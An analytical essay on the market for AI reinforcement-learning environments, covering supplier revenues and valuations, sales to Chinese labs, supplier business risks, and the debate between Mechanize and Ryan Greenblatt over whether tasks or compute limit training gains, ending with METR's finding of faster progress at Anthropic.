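Few published figures cover environments alone. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, but no source confirms that it spent the money. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, and at $20,000 each it would buy 50,000.

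Most other figures include all kinds of training data. In the same month, Hovde (2025) estimated in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* that each leading AI company spent roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation. This category includes labelled examples and ratings, so the two figures may overlap and shouldn't be added together.

SemiAnalysis' analysts expect AI companies' data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026. The article by 许 describes this sum once as money for data and once as money for reinforcement learning environment data. It is safer to read it as money for all data, because the largest known suppliers together sell far less than $10 billion, and most of them also sell data other than environments. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annualized revenue at close to $1 billion in January, and Mercor's reached $2 billion in June. The budgets may also include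 the cost of in-house teams.

Mercor's accounts are the most detailed. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a company financial document reported by The Information and summarized in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of that, or $559 million, came from AI model developers. The document has no separate figure for environments.

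Mercor describes the $2 billion as annual recurring revenue in Lazarus (2026), *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, but the figure is June's revenue multiplied by twelve. Sales were growing quickly, with revenue of $167 million in June against a monthly average of about $102 million over the half-year. But "recurring" makes the income sound more secure than it is, because customers who sign contracts for a quarter at a time can leave quickly.

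Stanciuc reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, invested in Plato, an environment specialist that builds simulated jobs. Investors in Bespoke Labs, another environment specialist, include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which are all potential customers.

| Specialist | Product | Funding announced in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeptune | Copies of office software | $43 million (March) | Riley |
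| Bespoke Labs | Simulated companies | $40 million over two rounds (July) | Dina |
| Halluminate | Finance environments | $30 million (October) | Shao |
| Plato | Simulated jobs | $16 million (October) | Stanciuc |

These add up to $129 million, little more than a third of the $350 million that Mercor raised in a single round in October 2025. Investors have valued broader data companies much more highly. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor was in talks in July to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, double its previous one. AfterQuery, which supplies training data, was valued at $300 million in April and a reported $3.2 billion by September (钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*). Such a fast rise is better evidence of investors' expectations than of how well the data trains models.

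### Sales to Chinese companies

Chinese AI companies buy from many of the same suppliers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments contributed a great deal to the abilities of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They offer no direct evidence of the sales.

Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. That averages about $83 million each, a small fraction of Hovde's estimate for leading AI companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, two data entrepreneurs gave Forbes the $500 million figure, based on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers all kinds of data services, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for environments.

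The best evidence of environment sales comes from a November 11 investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. ChinaTalk linked nine American suppliers, including Surge, Turing and AfterQuery, to work for Chinese companies, but the evidence varies and doesn't show that all nine sold environments.

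According to a September guide from Mercor, the company trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 model, which has 397 billion parameters, on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. Anyone can download the model, so the guide isn't evidence that Mercor sold anything to Alibaba.

China accounts for a small share of Mercor's business, about 2% of second-quarter revenue according to Roko's Basilisk. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that Foody has since put the share below 1%, though the two figures may cover different periods. AfterQuery depends much more on China, with at least $50 million in annual recurring revenue from Chinese customers.

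In December the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticized Mercor, a rival supplier, for selling training data to China. Foody confirmed that Mercor has Chinese customers but denied helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor still wants more of this business and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027.

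American suppliers also face new Chinese competitors. Huxiu reports that UniPat, a company less than a year old, was in talks in September to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba said to be leading the round. Another Chinese supplier reached a $1 billion valuation on $30 million in orders (Osawa, *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*). Its valuation is about 33 times its orders, whereas Mercor's $20 billion valuation would be about ten times its annualized revenue.

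Some Chinese buyers are dissatisfied with the data on sale. bayesiansapien (2026) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found that Chinese companies considered it "relatively poor quality" and often preferred to build environments themselves, which took a meaningful amount of their researchers' time. Huxiu describes buyers who now train models with and without a supplier's data to measure its effect, and who blacklist suppliers whose data is bad.

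### Business risks

The suppliers depend on very few customers. Mercor gets 91% of its revenue from model developers, so it would struggle to replace even one of the largest, and a startup with a single customer could fail if it lost the contract. Palazzolo writes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that data suppliers are important but "not absolutely crucial", and that AI companies have reduced their spending from time to time.

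Large buyers can also make suppliers compete with one another. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and has been the first customer of dozens. They think it wants many suppliers so that competition lowers prices and the startups' investors absorb part of the cost. Anthropic also requires most suppliers to use particular sandbox frameworks, the software that isolates and runs an environment. This makes its suppliers easier to manage and probably easier to replace.

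Buyers pay for a website copy only once, because they can reuse it for later models. Tasks bring more repeat business, since models learn to pass the old ones, but they can also lose value before they are sold. If a supplier spends three months writing tasks that the current model passes 5% of the time, and the next model passes them 90% of the time, much of that work loses its value to the most advanced buyers. Software copies also become outdated as the original changes, though they may still teach useful skills.

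Margins are thin for companies that rely on experts. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. It has told investors to expect 46% next year and 56% in 2030. A specialist that mostly writes software may do better. Halluminate's revenue is more than $5 million per employee, though it may also pay contractors, who wouldn't appear in its headcount.

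These margins also limit what an AI company can save by building in-house. If it hired the same experts at the same rates, it would save at most the third of the price that Mercor keeps, minus what it spent on its own recruiting, management and checking. For many projects, secrecy may therefore be a stronger reason than cost to build in-house.

Suppliers know what their customers plan to train, so customers need to trust them. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to Kourabi and Patel. After Meta took a large stake in Scale in 2025, several other AI companies mostly stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were ordering. Buteau cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave for this reason.

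A security breach can do similar damage. In March 2026 attackers broke into Mercor, and according to Huxiu the leak amounted to 4 terabytes. The company faces a class action. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and hadn't resumed it by late July. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that the breach could erode the advantage that American companies get from specialized data. Leaks especially hurt buyers of exclusive tasks, who have paid several times the normal price to keep those tasks from their rivals. Still, Mercor's sales kept growing after the breach, so most of its customers evidently stayed.

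### Whether to found an environment company

These risks make a strong case against starting such a firm. The few large buyers can hire the founders' experts, encourage competitors, or build the product themselves. Models can also write simple applications for a few dollars or less, which undercuts anyone selling basic website copies. A new firm would also face dozens of rivals, some backed by investors willing to fund losses.

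Suppliers reply that demand exceeds what anyone can produce at the required quality. When Mercor bought Deeptune, Foody wrote that a model can now learn almost any task that people can clearly define and score, and that "the constraint has shifted to the environments themselves". He has an obvious interest in this view, but one founder also complained to Barber and Denain that making enough good tasks was the limit on revenue. Mercor argues that human experts will remain essential in complex, high-stakes fields such as law, which would protect firms that have access to them.

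The reply is most convincing when applied to specialists in fields where public data is scarce and mistakes are hard to spot. Halluminate's sales suggest that a tiny firm can succeed there. The reply is much less convincing when applied to a firm that makes copies of ordinary websites or collects bug fixes, since models and free collections already supply both.

Mercor plans to rely less on model developers. It expects startups and large corporations to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Its fundraising documents list the bank Citi and the payments company Ramp as customers, but customers other than model developers so far provide only about 9% of its revenue.

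## Whether environments or compute limit further gains

Suppliers benefit when buyers believe environments are scarce, so their claims alone are weak evidence. Mechanize, which sells environments, has also made a cost argument that anyone can check. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, AI companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task to train their flagship models, because each task would use so much compute that buying cheaper tasks would waste more money than it saved.

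### Mechanize's cost argument

The calculation starts with the length of an attempt. An attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task took about 20,000 tokens, and in Mechanize's experience the tasks used to train the most advanced models already averaged about 100,000. Epoch AI had observed transcripts growing fivefold a year, which pointed to 500,000 tokens by August 2026. Erdil and colleagues priced the tokens at $15 per million, the market price of output from xAI's Grok 4, and assumed 64 attempts per task:

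500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480 per task per run

Companies use a task in several research and production runs. If they use it five times, the compute for that task costs $2,400. At the 2025 length of 100,000 tokens, it costs $480, which matches the claim that paying much less than $500 for a task was already inefficient.

The argument also requires data and compute to be complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. If a company spends $2,400 on attempts at a $100 task with a weak grader, it may get little for that money. Buying a better task for $1,000 instead would raise the total cost from $2,500 to $3,400, which would be worthwhile if the model learned at least 36% more.

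Several results support the idea that the supply of tasks limits further gains. When most of a task pool is saturated, as MATH12K was within a few dozen training steps, further compute is mostly wasted until someone adds new tasks. But compute can replace new tasks to some extent, since models can train on the same mathematics problems up to 25 times with little loss in performance, and companies can use compute to generate more tasks.

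Even if environments and compute are complements, a company with more compute needn't spend more on each task. It could instead buy ten times as many $100 tasks. Erdil and colleagues must also assume that quality is worth more than quantity, which is plausible for coding, but they don't measure it.

### Checking the arithmetic

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, posted *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up* in September 2025 and discussed the estimate with a reader in the comments. Greenblatt agreed that task spending would rise, but thought Mechanize had overstated the average by perhaps ten times or more, partly because market prices for tokens could easily be three times what the compute costs a company. Greenblatt also noted that companies train on many smaller tasks, which take fewer tokens.

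The number of attempts may be too high as well. Erdil and colleagues attribute the figure of 64 attempts per task to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero. The table changes one assumption at a time, and its last column shows how much more a model would have to learn from a $1,000 task than from a $100 task to justify the higher price.

| Assumption | Compute per run | Compute over five runs | Extra learning needed |
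|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's figures | $480 | $2,400 | 36% |
| Compute costs a third of the market price | $160 | $800 | 100% |
| 16 attempts per task | $120 | $600 | 129% |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt | $96 | $480 | 155% |
| 20,000 tokens per attempt | $19 | $96 | 459% |

The argument is therefore much stronger for long tasks than for short ones. If every figure is at its lowest, five runs would use only $8 of compute per task, and paying $1,000 for a task would be very hard to justify.

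In the post, Greenblatt estimated that the compute for a hard software engineering task costs $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. A reader of the version on Redwood Research's blog objected that this was 10 to 100 times too low, because a run might have 100 steps of about 100 attempts each, or 10,000 in total. But a task would get 10,000 attempts only if every step used that same task. In R1-Zero's training, each step used 32 different questions.

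The discount for market prices is also open to dispute. Erdil and colleagues chose the market price because a company that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell their output. This is reasonable when customers want more than the company can supply. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. During such a shortage, $2,400 may be closer than $800 to what a company gives up, if it could have sold the tokens at full price.

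A shortage of compute can strengthen the case for better tasks, because as chips become more valuable, it costs more to run them on tasks from which a model learns nothing.

### The prediction and 2026 prices

Mechanize's prediction has held for the best tasks but not for typical ones. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 in early 2026, and top software engineering tasks cost over $10,000 by July. These prices are closer to Greenblatt's view that companies might pay thousands for some high-quality tasks but not for the typical one. The comparison isn't quite fair to Mechanize, because the typical prices date from about half a year before its deadline.

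Prices depend on exclusivity as well as quality. At the usual premium for exclusive rights, a task that would otherwise sell for $400 to $500 could cost $2,000.

The average spending per task in a training pool is probably much lower than the average purchase price, because many tasks aren't bought. OpenSWE's builders spent roughly $160 on each task they kept, and models write a simple application with ten tasks for less than a dollar. Erdil and colleagues expected companies to move from procedurally generated tasks to work by full-time experts who spend months on a project, but DeepSeek and Reflection have published training pools with large numbers of generated or mined tasks. The leading American companies, which have the most compute at stake, don't publish what their pools contain.

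### A much lower break-even price

The small-model experiments by He and colleagues suggest a far lower limit on what a company should pay, since new environments were the best purchase only when they cost less than about $40 each. That is about 3.4 times the highest cost they measured, $11.80 per environment in software engineering.

A $20,000 website copy costs 500 times the $40 threshold, and a $300,000 copy of Slack costs 7,500 times the threshold. Software repositories come much closer to it. OpenSWE spent $891,000 on construction for 12,800 repositories, or about $70 each before training costs.

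But the threshold probably can't guide a leading company's purchases. The experiments used very small models and budgets, so $40 was large compared with the cost of compute for each task. That ratio can be very different for a large model. Suppose a company builds 300 tasks on a $20,000 copy of a website. At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task, it would spend $720,000 on compute, and the copy would add less than 3% to that cost. If the tasks were short and used only $96 of compute each, the copy would add about 69%.

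An improvement is also worth more to a company that can sell a better model to millions of customers than to a research team that gains a higher test score. But a large model might need fewer worlds to learn a general skill, or gain little from another thousand after training on thousands. He and colleagues advise builders to repeat the calculation with their own costs, and leave tests on the largest models to future work.

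### Spending on compute and data

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million spent in 2023. Spending has been growing fourfold a year, so the total for the four quarters to September 2026 was probably about $26 billion. If Anthropic spent the $1 billion it reportedly discussed spending on environments over roughly the same period, that would be about 4% of the total.

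OpenAI's spending is similarly weighted toward compute. Epoch AI reports that its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. SemiAnalysis estimates the whole industry's data budgets at just over $10 billion, about a fifth of OpenAI's compute spending alone.

These totals overstate the compute available for reinforcement learning, because much of the compute they count serves customers. Epoch AI's breakdowns of company spending therefore separate research and development compute from the rest. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026, which would be 38% of Brockman's total. That figure also includes pretraining and other experiments.

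Greenblatt made a narrower comparison in the exchange about Mechanize's estimate, expecting spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on reinforcement learning compute. The public figures aren't enough to confirm this. If Anthropic used 38% of its compute for research and development, as OpenAI apparently does, that share would cost about $10 billion in the year to September. If it spent $1 billion on environments, the ratio would be ten to one only if nearly all of the research and development compute went to reinforcement learning. If a third did, spending on environments would be about 30% of spending on reinforcement learning compute. Environments may therefore be a larger part of the cost of reinforcement learning than company totals suggest.

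### How a small expense can limit training

An input's share of spending doesn't show whether it limits progress. Suppose a company sets aside $1 billion for reinforcement learning compute and $50 million for tasks, and its model saturates the tasks after using $600 million of the compute. The remaining $400 million would mostly pay for attempts at tasks the model already passes every time. If the model saturated new tasks at the same rate, about $33 million more of them would be enough to make use of the remaining compute.

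If suppliers can deliver those tasks in time, the company will buy them, and they will remain a small expense because they are cheap relative to compute. If suppliers can't find enough reviewers to check the work, tasks limit the run even though they account for only 5% of the budget, and that share could be low because the company can't buy more.

Greenblatt's explanation for the tenfold gap fits this second case. Greenblatt argues that companies already have an industrial process for buying more compute, but would struggle to expand spending on environments quickly without wasting money. Barber and Denain's interviewees similarly said that quality control is hard to scale up quickly.

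The most direct test would take two copies of a large model late in training and spend the same extra money on each, buying more compute on the existing tasks for one and new tasks for the other. If new tasks helped much more, and the company still couldn't buy enough of them, tasks would be the limit. The *RLVE* experiment came close to this on a small scale. New environments helped a model that had stopped improving far more than extra compute on its old problems did. But those environments were puzzle generators that can make unlimited tasks, so the experiment is little evidence of how hard it would be to buy more office or legal tasks.

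Market data could also help identify a shortage of tasks. A shortage should raise the price of tasks of the same difficulty and quality, lengthen delivery times, and lead companies to move chips from reinforcement learning to other uses. But no public price series holds quality constant, and companies don't disclose how they reassign chips. High prices for the hardest software tasks could reflect a shortage or the cost of making them.

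### Limits on the compute side

Evidence that compute is scarce is easier to find, although unmet demand from customers doesn't prove that training runs are short of it. Training and serving customers compete for the same chips, so a company can have more good tasks than it has the compute to train on.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points to a more basic problem. In pretraining, the model gets something to learn from at every token. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, it has to finish an attempt before it gets a score, and that score carries at most one bit of information. At a pass rate p, the average is

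−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail score provides an average of 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.14 bits at 2%. An attempt of 500,000 tokens therefore takes 25 times as much compute as one of 20,000, but its score provides no more information. As tasks get longer, compute could limit training even if the supply of tasks were unlimited.

Spending money on better graders can save some compute. He et al. compared graders that scored only the final result with graders that also checked at least three intermediate steps. On the same tasks, the more detailed scores helped as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts.

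### Whether better environments would speed up progress

The AI researcher Kevin Lu has argued that scaling up environments is one of the main challenges for continued progress. Barber and Denain cite him in support of their view.

Greenblatt disagrees with people who go further and expect a jump in progress when companies replace their poor environments with good ones. Companies were already buying better environments in late 2024 and 2025, so those improvements probably contributed to the trend then. Future improvements would help sustain the trend, along with many other advances, and progress would slow without them. Companies that put more effort into environments would also have to take it from other work that was probably almost as useful.

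Greenblatt suggests that a large AI company could reasonably spend a twentieth of its budget on environments. At the largest companies that could be $1 billion, enough for a million tasks at $1,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000. Greenblatt also expects much of the improvement to come from learning how to make good environments, which would increase the value of both this spending and the compute used for training.

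The argument is weakest in assuming that companies had already obtained a fair share of the benefit of good environments by 2025. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, pointed out that OpenAI's rivals took a year and a half or more to match its early chatbots. By analogy, companies might need until 2026 or 2027 to do reinforcement learning on checkable tasks well. Greenblatt accepted that a late jump is possible if companies had missed most of the value of good environments, but found little public evidence that they had.

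### Models that build their own environments

If models could make good environments without much human help, a company could use compute to produce them, and compute would become the main limit. Better models could also write better environments, which could then be used to train even better models. A reader of the Redwood Research version of the post asked why Greenblatt didn't give this more weight.

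Greenblatt expected models to affect the supply of environments gradually, since they would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build excellent ones alone. Greenblatt guessed that an engineer needs a few days to create a high-quality new class of environment. To do this alone, a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, which Greenblatt expected in perhaps three years.

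Some of the work of building environments has turned out to be easier than expected. Models already install old repositories and write thousands of working applications, though many contain bugs. Checking and specialist knowledge now seem to be bigger obstacles than programming.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities, describes a way to do reinforcement learning without building environments. The model reads a passage, reasons about what comes next, and earns a reward if it predicts the next token correctly. Any text can supply both the tasks and their answers. But the model has to write out its reasoning to predict a single token, so the method avoids the shortage of tasks by using more compute. It also gives the model no practice in using software.

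### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

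The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

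According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

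This is good evidence that a shortage of environments didn't hold Anthropic to its earlier pace. It is weaker evidence that environments were plentiful, because progress might have been even faster with more of them. The measure also relies mostly on tasks with clear answers, for which environments are easiest to build and check. A company could speed up in coding and mathematics while still short of good tasks in law or management.

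The finding also complicates Greenblatt's forecast that progress would continue at a fairly steady rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that he had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the faster pace doesn't show that better environments caused a jump. If 80% of the extra speed came from AI assistance, everything else added only about 0.18 to the earlier rate of 1. Environments that people built would be part of that remainder, while any that Anthropic's models helped build could count as AI assistance.

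METR saw data that could help separate these causes, including reinforcement learning metrics and the compute used in each area of training. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks.
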